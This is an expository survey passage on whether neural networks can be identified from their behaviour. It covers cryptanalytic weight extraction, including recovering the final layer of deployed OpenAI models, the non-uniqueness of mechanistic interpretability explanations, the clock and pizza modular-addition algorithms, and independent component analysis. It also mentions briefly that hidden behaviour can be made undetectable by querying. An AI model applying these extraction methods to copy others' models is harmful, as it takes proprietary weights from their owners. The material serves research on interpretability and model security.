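Both networks output 0 for inputs up to 1, and their output then rises linearly to 4 at an input of 3 and stays at 4 for larger inputs. Reordering the units and rescaling them by positive factors can't turn one network into the other, because neither operation changes which side of its threshold a unit is active on.

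The coincidence comes from the identity $\text{ReLU}(t) - \text{ReLU}(-t) = t$. Turning round the unit at 1 subtracts $2(x-1)$ from the output, and turning round the unit at 3 adds $2(x-3)$. Together they change the output by −4 for every $x$, and adding 4 to the output bias cancels this. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *A Complete Symmetry Classification of Shallow ReLU Networks*, proves that for networks with one hidden layer this identity is the only source of ambiguity, apart from reordering, rescaling and obvious redundancies such as duplicate units.

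Exact cancellation is unlikely in a trained network, but near-cancellation can be a problem when there are many units. If the changes were +2 and −2.001, the two arrangements would give far-left slopes of 0 and 0.001, and an observer would need accurate measurements to tell them apart. With 30 bends, there are about a billion ways for the units to face. If we know the far-left slope to one part in a million, we should expect roughly a thousand of those arrangements to fit it.

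Extra inputs help because the output has a separate slope for each one. If a layer has no more units than inputs, and no unit's incoming weights are a linear combination of the other units' weights, the observer can find the directions by solving linear equations.

### Deeper ReLU networks

With two inputs, a unit's bend becomes a fold along a line. Consider a network with two first-layer units and one unit in the second layer:

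$$g(x,y) = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(y) - 1\big).$$

The second-layer unit switches on where $\text{ReLU}(x) + \text{ReLU}(y) = 1$. This is the line $y = 1$ when $x$ is negative, the diagonal $x + y = 1$ when both inputs are positive, and the line $x = 1$ when $y$ is negative. Its fold therefore bends where a first-layer unit switches on, whereas first-layer folds are straight. An observer who has mapped all the folds can use this difference to sort the units into layers. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Kording, 2019) used this geometry to reconstruct weights.

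A later unit can also hide part of an earlier unit's fold. In this network, the fold at $x = 0$ is visible only where $y > 1$, because otherwise the second-layer unit is off and the output is zero on both sides.

Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved in 2020 that the outputs of some multi-layer ReLU networks determine their weights. Their theorem covers networks whose layers never get wider from input to output and have at least two units each, not counting the output layer. For any such layout, the result holds for a whole region of weight settings, provided that each is compared only with typical alternatives. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) removed the restriction to typical alternatives and the requirement that layers never get wider. They also proved that the function can vary in as many independent ways as there are weights and biases,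 minus the number of hidden units, which is the count that gave five for the two-unit example.

The word "most" in Grillo and Montúfar's title refers to layouts, and it doesn't mean that most weight settings are identifiable. They also construct a region of settings in which removing any unit would change the function, yet the weights can still vary in other ways without changing it. Automata don't have this problem, because Moore's theorem makes the smallest machine with a given behaviour unique up to renaming its states. We can't tell from these theorems which kind of region a particular trained network is in.

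If the number of layers is also unknown, there are further rivals. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the example

$$\text{ReLU}\big(1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)\big) = \text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1).$$

Both sides leave numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, raise negative numbers to 0 and lower numbers above 1 to 1, but the left side uses two hidden layers and the right side uses one. Zhang and Bölcskei prove that a short list of rewriting rules accounts for all such equivalences between ReLU networks, apart from certain degenerate networks, when the inputs lie between 0 and 1. The rules come from a logic with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. We can therefore describe all the networks that compute the same function, even when there is more than one.

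### What cryptanalysts have recovered

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) argued that recovering weights is a codebreaking problem. Designers spend years making ciphers that keep their keys secret even from an attacker who can choose which messages to encrypt. Nobody designs ordinary networks to keep their weights secret against such an attacker, so Carlini and colleagues expected the weights to be recoverable. They tested this on networks they had trained themselves, trying to recover the weights from the changes in slope at the folds.

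| Units in each layer, from input to output | Weights | Queries | Largest error in any weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 1 | 210 | about 66,000 | about $10^{-11}$ |
| 80, 40, 20, 1 | 4,020 | about 370,000 | about $10^{-12}$ |
| 784, 32, 1 | 25,120 | about 600,000 | about $10^{-9}$ |
| 784, 128, 1 | 100,480 | about 3 million | about $10^{-9}$ |

Recovering the largest network, which was trained on images of handwritten digits, took less than an hour. For any input, the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 3 parts in 100 million.

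Writing down 100,480 weights at about 30 bits each takes 3 million bits. Each query returned a 64-bit number, so any method would have needed at least 47,000 queries. Carlini and colleagues used about 60 times as many, which is a modest excess given that their method also had to find the folds.

Before comparing a copy with the original network, Carlini and colleagues had to put the units of both in the same order and on the same scale. For some networks this matching failed, even though the copy's outputs agreed with the original's to within about $3 \times 10^{-14}$ on almost every input they tried. They suspected symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling, and the later theorems confirm that such symmetries exist.

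Their method was slow at finding the overall sign of each unit's weights. When a layer had more units than inputs, the time could double with every additional unit. The number of queries stayed manageable, so the outputs provided enough evidence before anyone had a fast way to use it. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez et al., 2023) presented a method whose running time grows only polynomially with the number of units. It was applied to an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 units and about 1.2 million weights. In the seventh hidden layer, the method gave the wrong sign for 3 of the 256 units, and its confidence scores were low for all three.

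These experiments assumed that the observer knew the number of layers and the width of each. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, recovered both along with the weights for a range of ReLU networks. If an observer assumes that a layer has ten units when it has seven, the weights recovered for the next layer end in three zeros. Like the far-left slope of 5, these zeros can show that the assumed class is wrong.

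Other researchers have studied different kinds of units and layers. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, recovered networks whose units pass on a fraction of a negative total instead of replacing it with zero. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) addresses convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights across a whole image.

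The known result for the large language models that companies offer to the public is much more limited. Nicholas Carlini and others reported in 2024 that they had recovered only the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. The last layer turns a list of internal numbers into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If there were two internal numbers and three tokens, the three scores, treated as the coordinates of a point, would always lie on one plane. With longer lists, the scores lie in a space of more dimensions, and counting those dimensions gives the number of internal numbers.

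The scores alone determine the last layer only up to a reversible mixing of its inputs, a much larger symmetry than reordering and rescaling. For example, we could replace the two internal numbers with their sum and difference and adjust the last layer to undo the change, and every score would stay the same. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) treats work on output layers as separate from work on a model's internal weights, and studies one type of internal block in isolation.

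### Where recovery fails

Some weights have no effect on the output. Suppose a unit in a later layer computes $\text{ReLU}(-h_1 - h_2 - 1)$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the outputs of earlier ReLU units. These are never negative, so the input to the ReLU is never above −1 and the unit is always off. Any other weights that keep it off would give the same network output, so an observer can't tell which weights the unit has. A unit that is always on is also hard to identify, because it produces no fold and its effect is mixed with that of other units.

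A unit that rarely turns on leaves evidence in the outputs, but an observer may not find it. Suppose a network accepts 20 inputs between 0 and 1, and one unit computes $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + \dots + x_{20} - 19.5)$. Only about 4 in $10^{25}$ random inputs turn it on, so someone testing at random would almost certainly miss it, while someone who set every input to 1 would find it at once. Carlini and colleagues partly avoided this problem by allowing any input, including numbers far outside the usual range.

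Under standard cryptographic assumptions, one can build systems with hidden behaviour that no feasible amount of querying would reveal.

Rounding the outputs removes evidence too. The output of $2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1.01)$ never exceeds 0.02, so rounding it to one decimal place always gives 0 and hides both units. According to *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026), existing methods generally need 64-bit arithmetic and small or simple networks, and do not apply to the paper's own test models, which are larger convolutional networks that use 16-bit arithmetic.

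An observer who sees only labels gets even less information. If the network for $f$ reported only whether its output was positive, the label would change once, at $x = 5/3$, and the observer could not detect the bends at 1 and 3. The one-piece function $3x - 5$ would give the same labels. When a network has more than one input, the boundary between two labels is a surface that bends where it crosses a fold, so labels can reveal more. But one of ten possible labels supplies at most 3.3 bits, so recovering the 100,480 weights to the same accuracy would take at least 900,000 labels.

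Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, tested recovery from labels on an image classifier with four hidden layers. For each layer, they assumed they had already recovered all the earlier ones perfectly, so the experiment didn't show how errors would build up. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025) questions whether the method runs in polynomial time, as the earlier title claims.

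Errors build up with depth because the observer must use estimates of the earlier layers to work out the inputs to later ones. Carlini and colleagues found that an error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer became $10^{-4}$ in the second, which could be enough to make the third unrecoverable. They avoided this by refining their estimate of each layer before moving to the next. Depth also makes weights harder to recover because, on average, about half of the units are off for any given input, and the weights leading out of them then have no effect.

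### From weights to an explanation

The weights of a network as small as $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(x-1)$ are almost an explanation of it, since anyone can work through its three linear pieces and see that it limits $x$ to the range from 0 to 1. Someone who recovers all 100,480 weights of the digit network can copy it and predict every output, but they will not find a comparable description of how it recognises a digit by reading the weights.

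Rescaling makes the recovered weights harder to interpret, because a large weight may only compensate for a small one in the next layer. A better recovery method would not remove this difficulty. A network's developers have its exact weights from the start, and researchers with the same access still disagree about what such weights compute.

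## Finding the algorithm inside a trained network

Someone who has a network's weights can calculate the activation of every unit (the number it passes on) for any input, and can change activations while the network runs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use this access to work out which algorithm a trained network runs. Since the weights are known, the question is whether they determine a single account of what the network does.

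### Circuits and swaps

Suppose a network has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, each 0 (false) or 1 (true), and computes "exclusive or". It has two hidden units, $h = \text{ReLU}(x+y)$ and $k = \text{ReLU}(x+y-1)$, and it outputs "true" if $h - 2k$ is more than 1/2.

| Inputs | $h$ | $k$ | $h-2k$ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both false | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |
| one true | 1 | 0 | 1 | true |
| both true | 2 | 1 | 0 | false |

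To test whether some part of a network is a circuit for a task, a researcher can remove everything else and check whether the answers stay the same. Here the circuit needs both units. Without $k$, the output for two true inputs would be 2, and the network would wrongly answer "true".

Since $h$ always equals the number of true inputs, perhaps the network counts them and outputs "true" if the count is one. We can test this with an interchange intervention, in which we run the network on one set of inputs, record an activation, and put that value into a run on another set. If we take $h$ from a run with both inputs true and put it into a run with both false, then $h = 2$ and $k = 0$, so the network outputs "true", although a count of two should give "false".

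On a better interpretation, $h$ encodes whether at least one input is true, $k$ encodes whether both are, and the network outputs "true" when at least one input is true but not both. This interpretation predicts the output after every possible swap. An algorithm is causally aligned with a network if swapping the value of a step in the algorithm always has the same effect as swapping the corresponding activations in the network. Researchers measure this alignment by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the algorithm and the network give the same output.

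### Every explanation of a very small network

Méloux and colleagues asked how many explanations pass such tests. They studied networks that compute "exclusive or" and have few enough units to search almost exhaustively. To search them, they used two strategies that researchers use on larger models.

The circuit-first strategy is to find a circuit, the part of the network that computes the output, and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible circuit by itself and kept those that made no mistakes. They then searched each circuit layer by layer for cut-offs that divided a neuron's activations into 0s and 1s so that the neuron behaved like a logic gate, such as "and" or "or". They counted two interpretations as one if they differed only in which value was called 0 and which was called 1.

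The algorithm-first strategy starts with a formula, such as "$x$ or $y$, but not both", and looks for neurons that could carry out its steps. Méloux and colleagues tried every assignment of steps to groups of neurons and kept those with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. They discarded larger assignments when a smaller one also worked. They tested two formulas on the network below.

| What they counted in one network | Number found |
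|---|---|
| Circuits that compute "exclusive or" by themselves | 85 |
| Interpretations per circuit, on average | 535.8 |
| Interpretations in total | 45,543 |
| Perfect assignments of the two formulas to neurons | 159 |

Both formulas had perfect assignments, so the test identified neither the algorithm nor its location.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the search on many networks. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect assignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

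They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s. Its last few layers were small enough to search and contained 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain any valid circuit, the whole network contains at least that many.

### Rivals, copies and rewordings

These counts mix several kinds of difference. We could add a third unit $h'$, an exact copy of $h$, to the hand-built network and change the output to $h + h' - 4k$. The network would still work, and it would also work if we removed either $h$ or $h'$. It therefore has three perfect circuits, but they all use the same mechanism and differ only in whether they include a redundant copy.

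We could instead add two units that compute $\text{ReLU}(x-y)$ and $\text{ReLU}(y-x)$, and add their outputs to $h - 2k$. The new pair computes "exclusive or" by checking for one input without the other. Either pair computes "exclusive or" on its own, so the network runs two mechanisms side by side. Each account correctly describes one mechanism, and would be false only as a claim about the whole network.

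Two accounts are real rivals if they imply different results for some intervention. "$h$ counts the true inputs" and "$h$ registers at least one true input" are rivals, and a single swap ruled one of them out.

Many of the interpretations that Méloux and colleagues counted may be rivals that nobody has tested this way. They list 24 interpretations of one circuit, from a different "exclusive or" network that had 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. In half of the 24, one neuron's cut-off is −0.003 and the neuron means "not both", while in the other half the cut-off is 0.321 and the neuron means "neither". For both to fit, the neuron must have three levels of activation, one for each number of true inputs, and each cut-off ignores the difference between two of them. Swapping activations between these levels could show which difference the rest of the circuit uses, unless it uses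 both.

Two other interpretations on the list differ only in the final gate. If $P$ and $Q$ are the last two hidden neurons, the output is "not $P$" in one interpretation and "$Q$ and not $P$" in the other. These gates disagree only when $P$ and $Q$ are both false, which never happens on any input. This case is like an unused transition in an automaton, except that a researcher with access to the network can set both neurons to "false" and observe the output.

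The algorithm-first search, which did use swaps, left far less variety in the same network. Only 4 of the 56 formulas that Méloux and colleagues wrote down passed, with 12 assignments between them. One is "$x$ or $y$, but not both", a second works out the same answer and then checks "$x$ or $y$" again, and the other two are these formulas rewritten with "not" in different places. The assignments for each formula differ only in which of two neurons in a layer does a given step. By this reading, the network has one method, whose steps could be in several places.

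The non-uniqueness still matters, because someone who wants to edit the "or" step needs to know where it is, and the test allows more than one answer. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would help, and ask whether we should reject an entirely different account just because it uses one more node.

### Groups of neurons in language models

Researchers can enumerate the subsets of a small group of neurons, though not the circuits of a large language model. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) does this, following a demonstration by the company Goodfire. The language model Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When Goodfire removed 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons made little difference. This shows that the group matters, but not whether removing only four of its neurons,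 or a different four, would have had the same effect.

Yavuz used smaller models and two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. The intermediate answer is Simba and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and tested all $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ subsets of them, replacing the activations in each subset with those from a simpler question, "Who is the main character?" An answer "flipped" if the model's score for the intermediate answer rose above its score for the final one.

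| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answers that flipped with all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Answers that flipped with 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Size of the smallest subset that flipped an answer | 1 to 6 | 1 to 8 | 1 to 7 |
| Flipped questions with two separate subsets that each worked | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

The separate subsets need not be separate mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the model's preference for "Scar" by 0.7. If the preference starts at 3, any five neurons flip the answer, so there are 792 smallest subsets, and many pairs share no neurons. If it starts at 5, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap. The number of "alternative circuits" then depends on how strongly the model preferred "Scar" to begin with.

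The results fit this picture fairly well. The neurons' effects roughly added up, though a subset's effect was usually somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Separate subsets worked for 13 of the 15 flipped questions where the initial preference was below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 where it was higher. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data, so this difference needs to be tested on new data. Yavuz also tested only 12 preselected neurons per question, and judged the separate subsets by the models' scores without checking the text the models would write.

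Other evidence suggests that circuits in large language models can differ more deeply. Yavuz cites *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which found structurally different circuits for the same task, all of them sparse and faithful to the model's behaviour.

A group of neurons can also pass the usual checks even if it has nothing to do with the content of the question. In another experiment, Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose the capital of a country from two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect was similar on new questions. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question.

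The Lion King neurons did better on this check, since neurons selected for one question had much weaker effects on the others. But part of their effect was still general disruption, because activations taken from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably.

### The clock and the pizza

Researchers have studied one task closely enough to compare rival algorithms in detail. A network receives two whole numbers and must return the remainder after dividing their sum by a fixed number. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues reported that a small transformer did this in much the same way as we add hours on a clock. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) describes the network as turning each number into a rotation, combining the two rotations using a trigonometric identity, and then rotating back by each possible answer to find which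 fits. Nanda and colleagues also followed the network through training, which, according to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), they divided into memorisation, circuit formation and clean-up.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar networks on the numbers from 0 to 58, with 59 as the divisor, and found that they often use a different algorithm, called the "pizza". It also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two being added. The table illustrates why this works, using pairs that all add up to 1 on a 12-hour dial.

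| Pair | Angles | Direction of the halfway point from the centre | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0° and 30° | 15° | 0.97 |
| 5 and 8 | 150° and 240° | 195° | 0.71 |
| 10 and 3 | 300° and 90° | 15° | 0.26 |

The halfway points lie on one line through the centre. Doubling either direction, 15° or 195°, gives 30°, which is the position of 1. ReLU units can approximate this doubling because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$, and the absolute value $|t|$ equals $\text{ReLU}(t) + \text{ReLU}(-t)$. The clock algorithm must multiply numbers from the two inputs, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that combines information from different positions.

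The pizza algorithm works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the centre is halfway between 1 and 7 and also halfway between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers no two are exactly opposite, but some come close. The networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle isn't on another. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with one circle, it got 32.8 per cent of the sums right, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

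A trained clock network and a trained pizza network can give the same answer to all $59^2 = 3{,}481$ sums, so nobody could distinguish them by their answers. But a network also gives every possible answer $c$ a score, and on a single circle these scores follow different formulas:

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

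Here $a$ and $b$ are the inputs, and $w$ is the angle on the circle between one number and the next. Both scores are highest at the correct answer, but the pizza score is lower when $a$ and $b$ are far apart on the circle. In one network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores from each circle, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent. Other tests of the networks' internal workings gave consistent results.

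Which algorithm a network learned depended on its design. Zhong and colleagues gradually varied the strength of attention and found that the learned algorithm changed fairly sharply from pizza to clock as attention got stronger. They also thought some networks might combine the two algorithms. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly placed the numbers on circles, and the paper did not explain most of the others.

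### Two algorithms or one

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Either remainder alone would leave several possibilities.

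Since 59 is prime, it has no smaller divisors to use in this way. McCracken and colleagues say that networks do something similar with approximate groups. A neuron responds when the answer lies in some stretch of its circle, which might include half of all the numbers. Neurons that use other circles respond to other sets, and the right answer gets the most support overall.

A theorem in the paper shows that a few circles are enough. With 59 numbers, four circles chosen at random give at least an even chance that the right answer to a sum scores higher than every wrong one by more than a tenth of the maximum score. With 5,900 numbers, eight circles would be enough.

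In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) group all the neurons that use the same circle, study each group as a whole, and compare the groups across hundreds of circuits. They conclude that networks with and without trainable attention represent the numbers in geometrically equivalent ways, and reject the claim that the two designs lead to different circuits.

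Part of this disagreement is about the level of description. McCracken and colleagues point out that a standard graph-search method is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the list of places to visit as a queue or a linked list. At that level, the clock and the pizza can be one algorithm. But predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong requires a more detailed description. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle, their pizza network failed completely at certain differences between $a$ and $b$, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference.

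A general description also fits more networks because it specifies less about each one. To show that their description is still informative, McCracken and colleagues replaced the neurons' activity with simple waves of the kind the description predicts. The networks kept their accuracy across a wide range of designs and training settings.

Two explanations of how networks perform a related task look more like true rivals. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued that networks trained to combine permutations (reorderings of a list) represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. According to McCracken and colleagues, Dashiell Stander and colleagues trained networks under identical conditions and found that the networks sorted the permutations into groups instead. Both teams had full access to the weights, yet they arrived at different plausible algorithms.

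### When the alignment map does the work

Each step of the algorithm had its own unit in the hand-built network, but in a larger network a step may be spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use an alignment map, which translates a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two runs, translate the result back into activations, and let the network finish its calculation.

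Sutter and colleagues prove that an unrestricted map can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. Their proof assumes that a layer gives different activations for every input, so a flexible enough map can identify the input from the activations. The map can then compute the algorithm's next step and store the result in one of the new coordinates. After the swap, it can produce activations that make the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm requires, so the interpreter has supplied the structure, as with Putnam's rock.

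The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, every layer keeps different inputs distinct, every layer can lead to every output, the network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in order, and the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues think these assumptions are reasonable for language models, though some can fail.

Their experiments show that computers can often find such maps. One task was to work out who receives something in a sentence, such as one in which Kristi gives Juana a mango. The algorithm for this task had a single hidden step, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, it matched a model with 410 million weights almost perfectly from the start of training to the end. On another task, however, an algorithm that began by copying part of the input matched only about half the time, apparently because the map was still not flexible enough.

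### How to limit the map

One remedy is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones, which can do little more than rotate the coordinates. This assumes that networks store information in a linear form. In the 410-million-weight model, the match under a linear map improved along with the model's performance, as we would hope if the map were measuring something in the model. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to take this as support for linear maps but admit they can't justify it formally. There is also evidence that networks store some information nonlinearly, which a linear map would miss.

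Description length offers a less rigid limit, as it did for the invented stock-market language. Suppose a layer has 64 neurons and the map is a rotation. A rotation in 64 dimensions has $64 \times 63 / 2 = 2{,}016$ adjustable numbers, which take about 16,000 bits to record at 8 bits each. If each swap has two possible results, 10,000 swaps supply at most 10,000 bits, so even a perfect score might reflect only the choice of map. That explanation is ruled out if the score is still perfect after 100,000 swaps. For a flexible map with a million adjustable numbers, ruling it out would take more than 8 million swaps. The exact figures depend on how precisely we record the numbers. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers proposed similar penalties for probes but never agreed on how to trade simplicity against accuracy.

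Testing the map on new cases removes the need to measure its length. Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible map did badly on sentences with names absent from its training data. This is strong evidence against that map, but the choice of new cases matters, since the same kind of map had succeeded on new sentences with familiar names. New interventions can also serve as tests. If an interpretation holds when one step is changed, it should also hold when two steps are changed at once, or under combinations of values that no ordinary input produces, such as $P$ and $Q$ both being false.

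Some researchers would accept several explanations and ask what each is for. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which Aleksandar Makelov and others warned that swapping activations can open a "dormant pathway", a route the network doesn't normally use. The resulting explanation would misrepresent how the network usually works. Zhengxuan Wu and others replied, among other things, that the explanation still allowed people to predict and control the network's behaviour.

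Whether that is enough depends on the kind of control needed. The hand-built network has two mechanisms, and either one predicts every answer, so someone who only wants predictions can use whichever is easier. But stopping the network from computing "exclusive or" requires finding both, because the network still gives the right answers if only one is removed.

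## Finding the features a network uses

Understanding an algorithm inside a network also requires knowing what the network's activations represent. For each token, a layer of the small language model GPT-2 outputs 768 numbers, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore look for features, such as "this text is in French", that the network represents as directions in its activations rather than as single neurons. They can record as many activations as they like, but different sets of directions might explain the recordings equally well.

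### Independent sources

Suppose a layer has two neurons, which represent two properties, $s_1$ and $s_2$, that vary independently. Each property has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Plotted against each other, they form a round cloud of points with density

$$\frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2},$$

which depends only on a point's distance from the centre. If each neuron carries one property, we see this cloud. But the neurons could instead carry the mixtures

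$$x_1 = \frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad x_2 = \frac{s_2-s_1}{\sqrt 2},$$

which amounts to rotating the cloud by 45 degrees. The rotated cloud looks the same, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. Any other angle gives the same result, so no amount of data reveals the original axes.

Now suppose each property is +1 or −1, like a coin toss. The points form the four corners of a square. After the same rotation, $x_1$ can be $\sqrt2$, 0 or $-\sqrt2$, and so can $x_2$. If $x_1$ is $\sqrt2$, both properties must be +1, so $x_2$ must be 0. The mixtures are therefore not independent, although their correlation is still zero. Only rotations by a multiple of 90 degrees give independent coordinates, and these just swap the properties or reverse their signs.

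Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this difference to separate mixed signals, such as two voices recorded by two microphones. It looks for a linear change of coordinates that makes the signals independent. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) states Pierre Comon's theorem, on which the method is based. If the mixing is linear and reversible, the sources are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, then the mixture determines the sources up to order and scale. The proof uses the fact that two weighted sums of independent variables can be independent only if every variable that appears in both is Gaussian.

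### Nonlinear mixing

If the mixing can be nonlinear, having non-Gaussian sources is no longer enough to recover them. We can rotate each point in the round cloud by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre, as in a whirlpool. Each point stays on its own circle, and the points were already spread evenly round every circle, so the cloud doesn't change. The new coordinates are still independent Gaussians, but each is a mixture of the original sources. The same method works for other continuous sources if we first stretch each one separately until it is Gaussian, then apply the rotation and undo the stretching.

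Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that nonlinear ICA has no unique solution without further restrictions. Machine-learning researchers face the same problem when they try to learn "disentangled" representations, in which each coordinate corresponds to one factor behind the data, such as an object's colour or size. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018), Locatello and colleagues proved that for any model with two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many other models produce exactly the same data from entangled versions of those factors. No method can therefore identify the right model from the data alone.

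The theorem covers arbitrary data, but *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that real data may have structure that leads some learning methods to the right factors. Even then, the factors a method finds depend on its built-in biases as well as on the data.

Extra observations can replace some of these preferences. Suppose each recording of the two Gaussian sources is labelled "weekday" or "weekend". On weekdays $s_1$ has variance 9 and $s_2$ has variance 1, and at weekends the variances are swapped, so the cloud is a wide ellipse on weekdays and a tall one at weekends. The 45-degree mixtures now have a covariance of −4 on weekdays and +4 at weekends, so they are no longer independent under either label. Only the original axes give independent components under both. A second agent with a different discount factor helped to identify rewards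 in much the same way.

Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, proved a version of this for nonlinear mixing. If the sources are independent given the label, and the label affects their distributions strongly and in sufficiently varied ways, the data determine each source up to a reversible change of its own scale. Two labels may not provide enough variation. The label can be any "auxiliary variable", such as a class label or the past values of a time series (*Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling*, 2022). Khemakhem and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, extended the approach to noisy data and to a common type of network that learns to generate data from hidden variables.

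A researcher studying a language model could use the language or subject of each text as the label. But the features would have to be independent among texts with the same label, which seems unlikely for features such as "Einstein" and "physics".

### When a sparse code is unique

Linear ICA of this kind can't find more sources than there are neurons. But a language model may have many more features than neurons, an arrangement called superposition. The model could still keep the features distinct if only a few were active at a time.

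Suppose a layer with two neurons has three features, in directions at 0, 60 and 120 degrees. If only one feature is active at a time, the activations lie on three lines through the origin, and we can read the directions off a plot. If two are active at a time, with positive or negative strengths, the activations can fall anywhere in the plane. Any three directions could then reconstruct every point using two active features, as long as no two lie on the same line.

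Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give a general condition for uniqueness. The columns of a matrix $A$, called the dictionary, are the feature directions. A list $a$ contains the features' strengths, at most $k$ of which are not zero, and the activation is $Aa$. The dictionary satisfies the "spark condition" if two different lists of this kind never give the same activation:

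$$Aa_1 = Aa_2 \quad\text{only if}\quad a_1 = a_2.$$

If there are at least $2k$ features, this means that no direction in any group of $2k$ is a linear combination of the others in that group. The three directions in the plane satisfy the condition for $k=1$ but not for $k=2$.

Hillar and Sommer proved that if the true dictionary satisfies the spark condition and the data include enough combinations of features, then any dictionary of the same size that reconstructs all the data with $k$ active features is the true one, up to order and scale. The proof is short for $k=1$. Suppose we have one activation for each of $m$ features, and a rival dictionary also has $m$ directions. Each true direction must be a multiple of some rival direction. Two true directions can't be multiples of the same rival direction, because they would then be multiples of each other, which the spark condition rules out.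 The two dictionaries therefore match one to one.

Sparsity helps rule out wrong dictionaries, much as redundancy in a message helps rule out wrong keys to a cipher, because a wrong dictionary would need too many active features to reconstruct the data. But the theorem can require an enormous amount of data. One version requires $k+1$ random activations from every possible set of $k$ features, or $(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$ in total, where $m$ is the number of features. With 16 features, three of them active, that is 2,240. With 16,384 features and 64 active, a typical size for work on language models, it is about $10^{182}$. Much less data might be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

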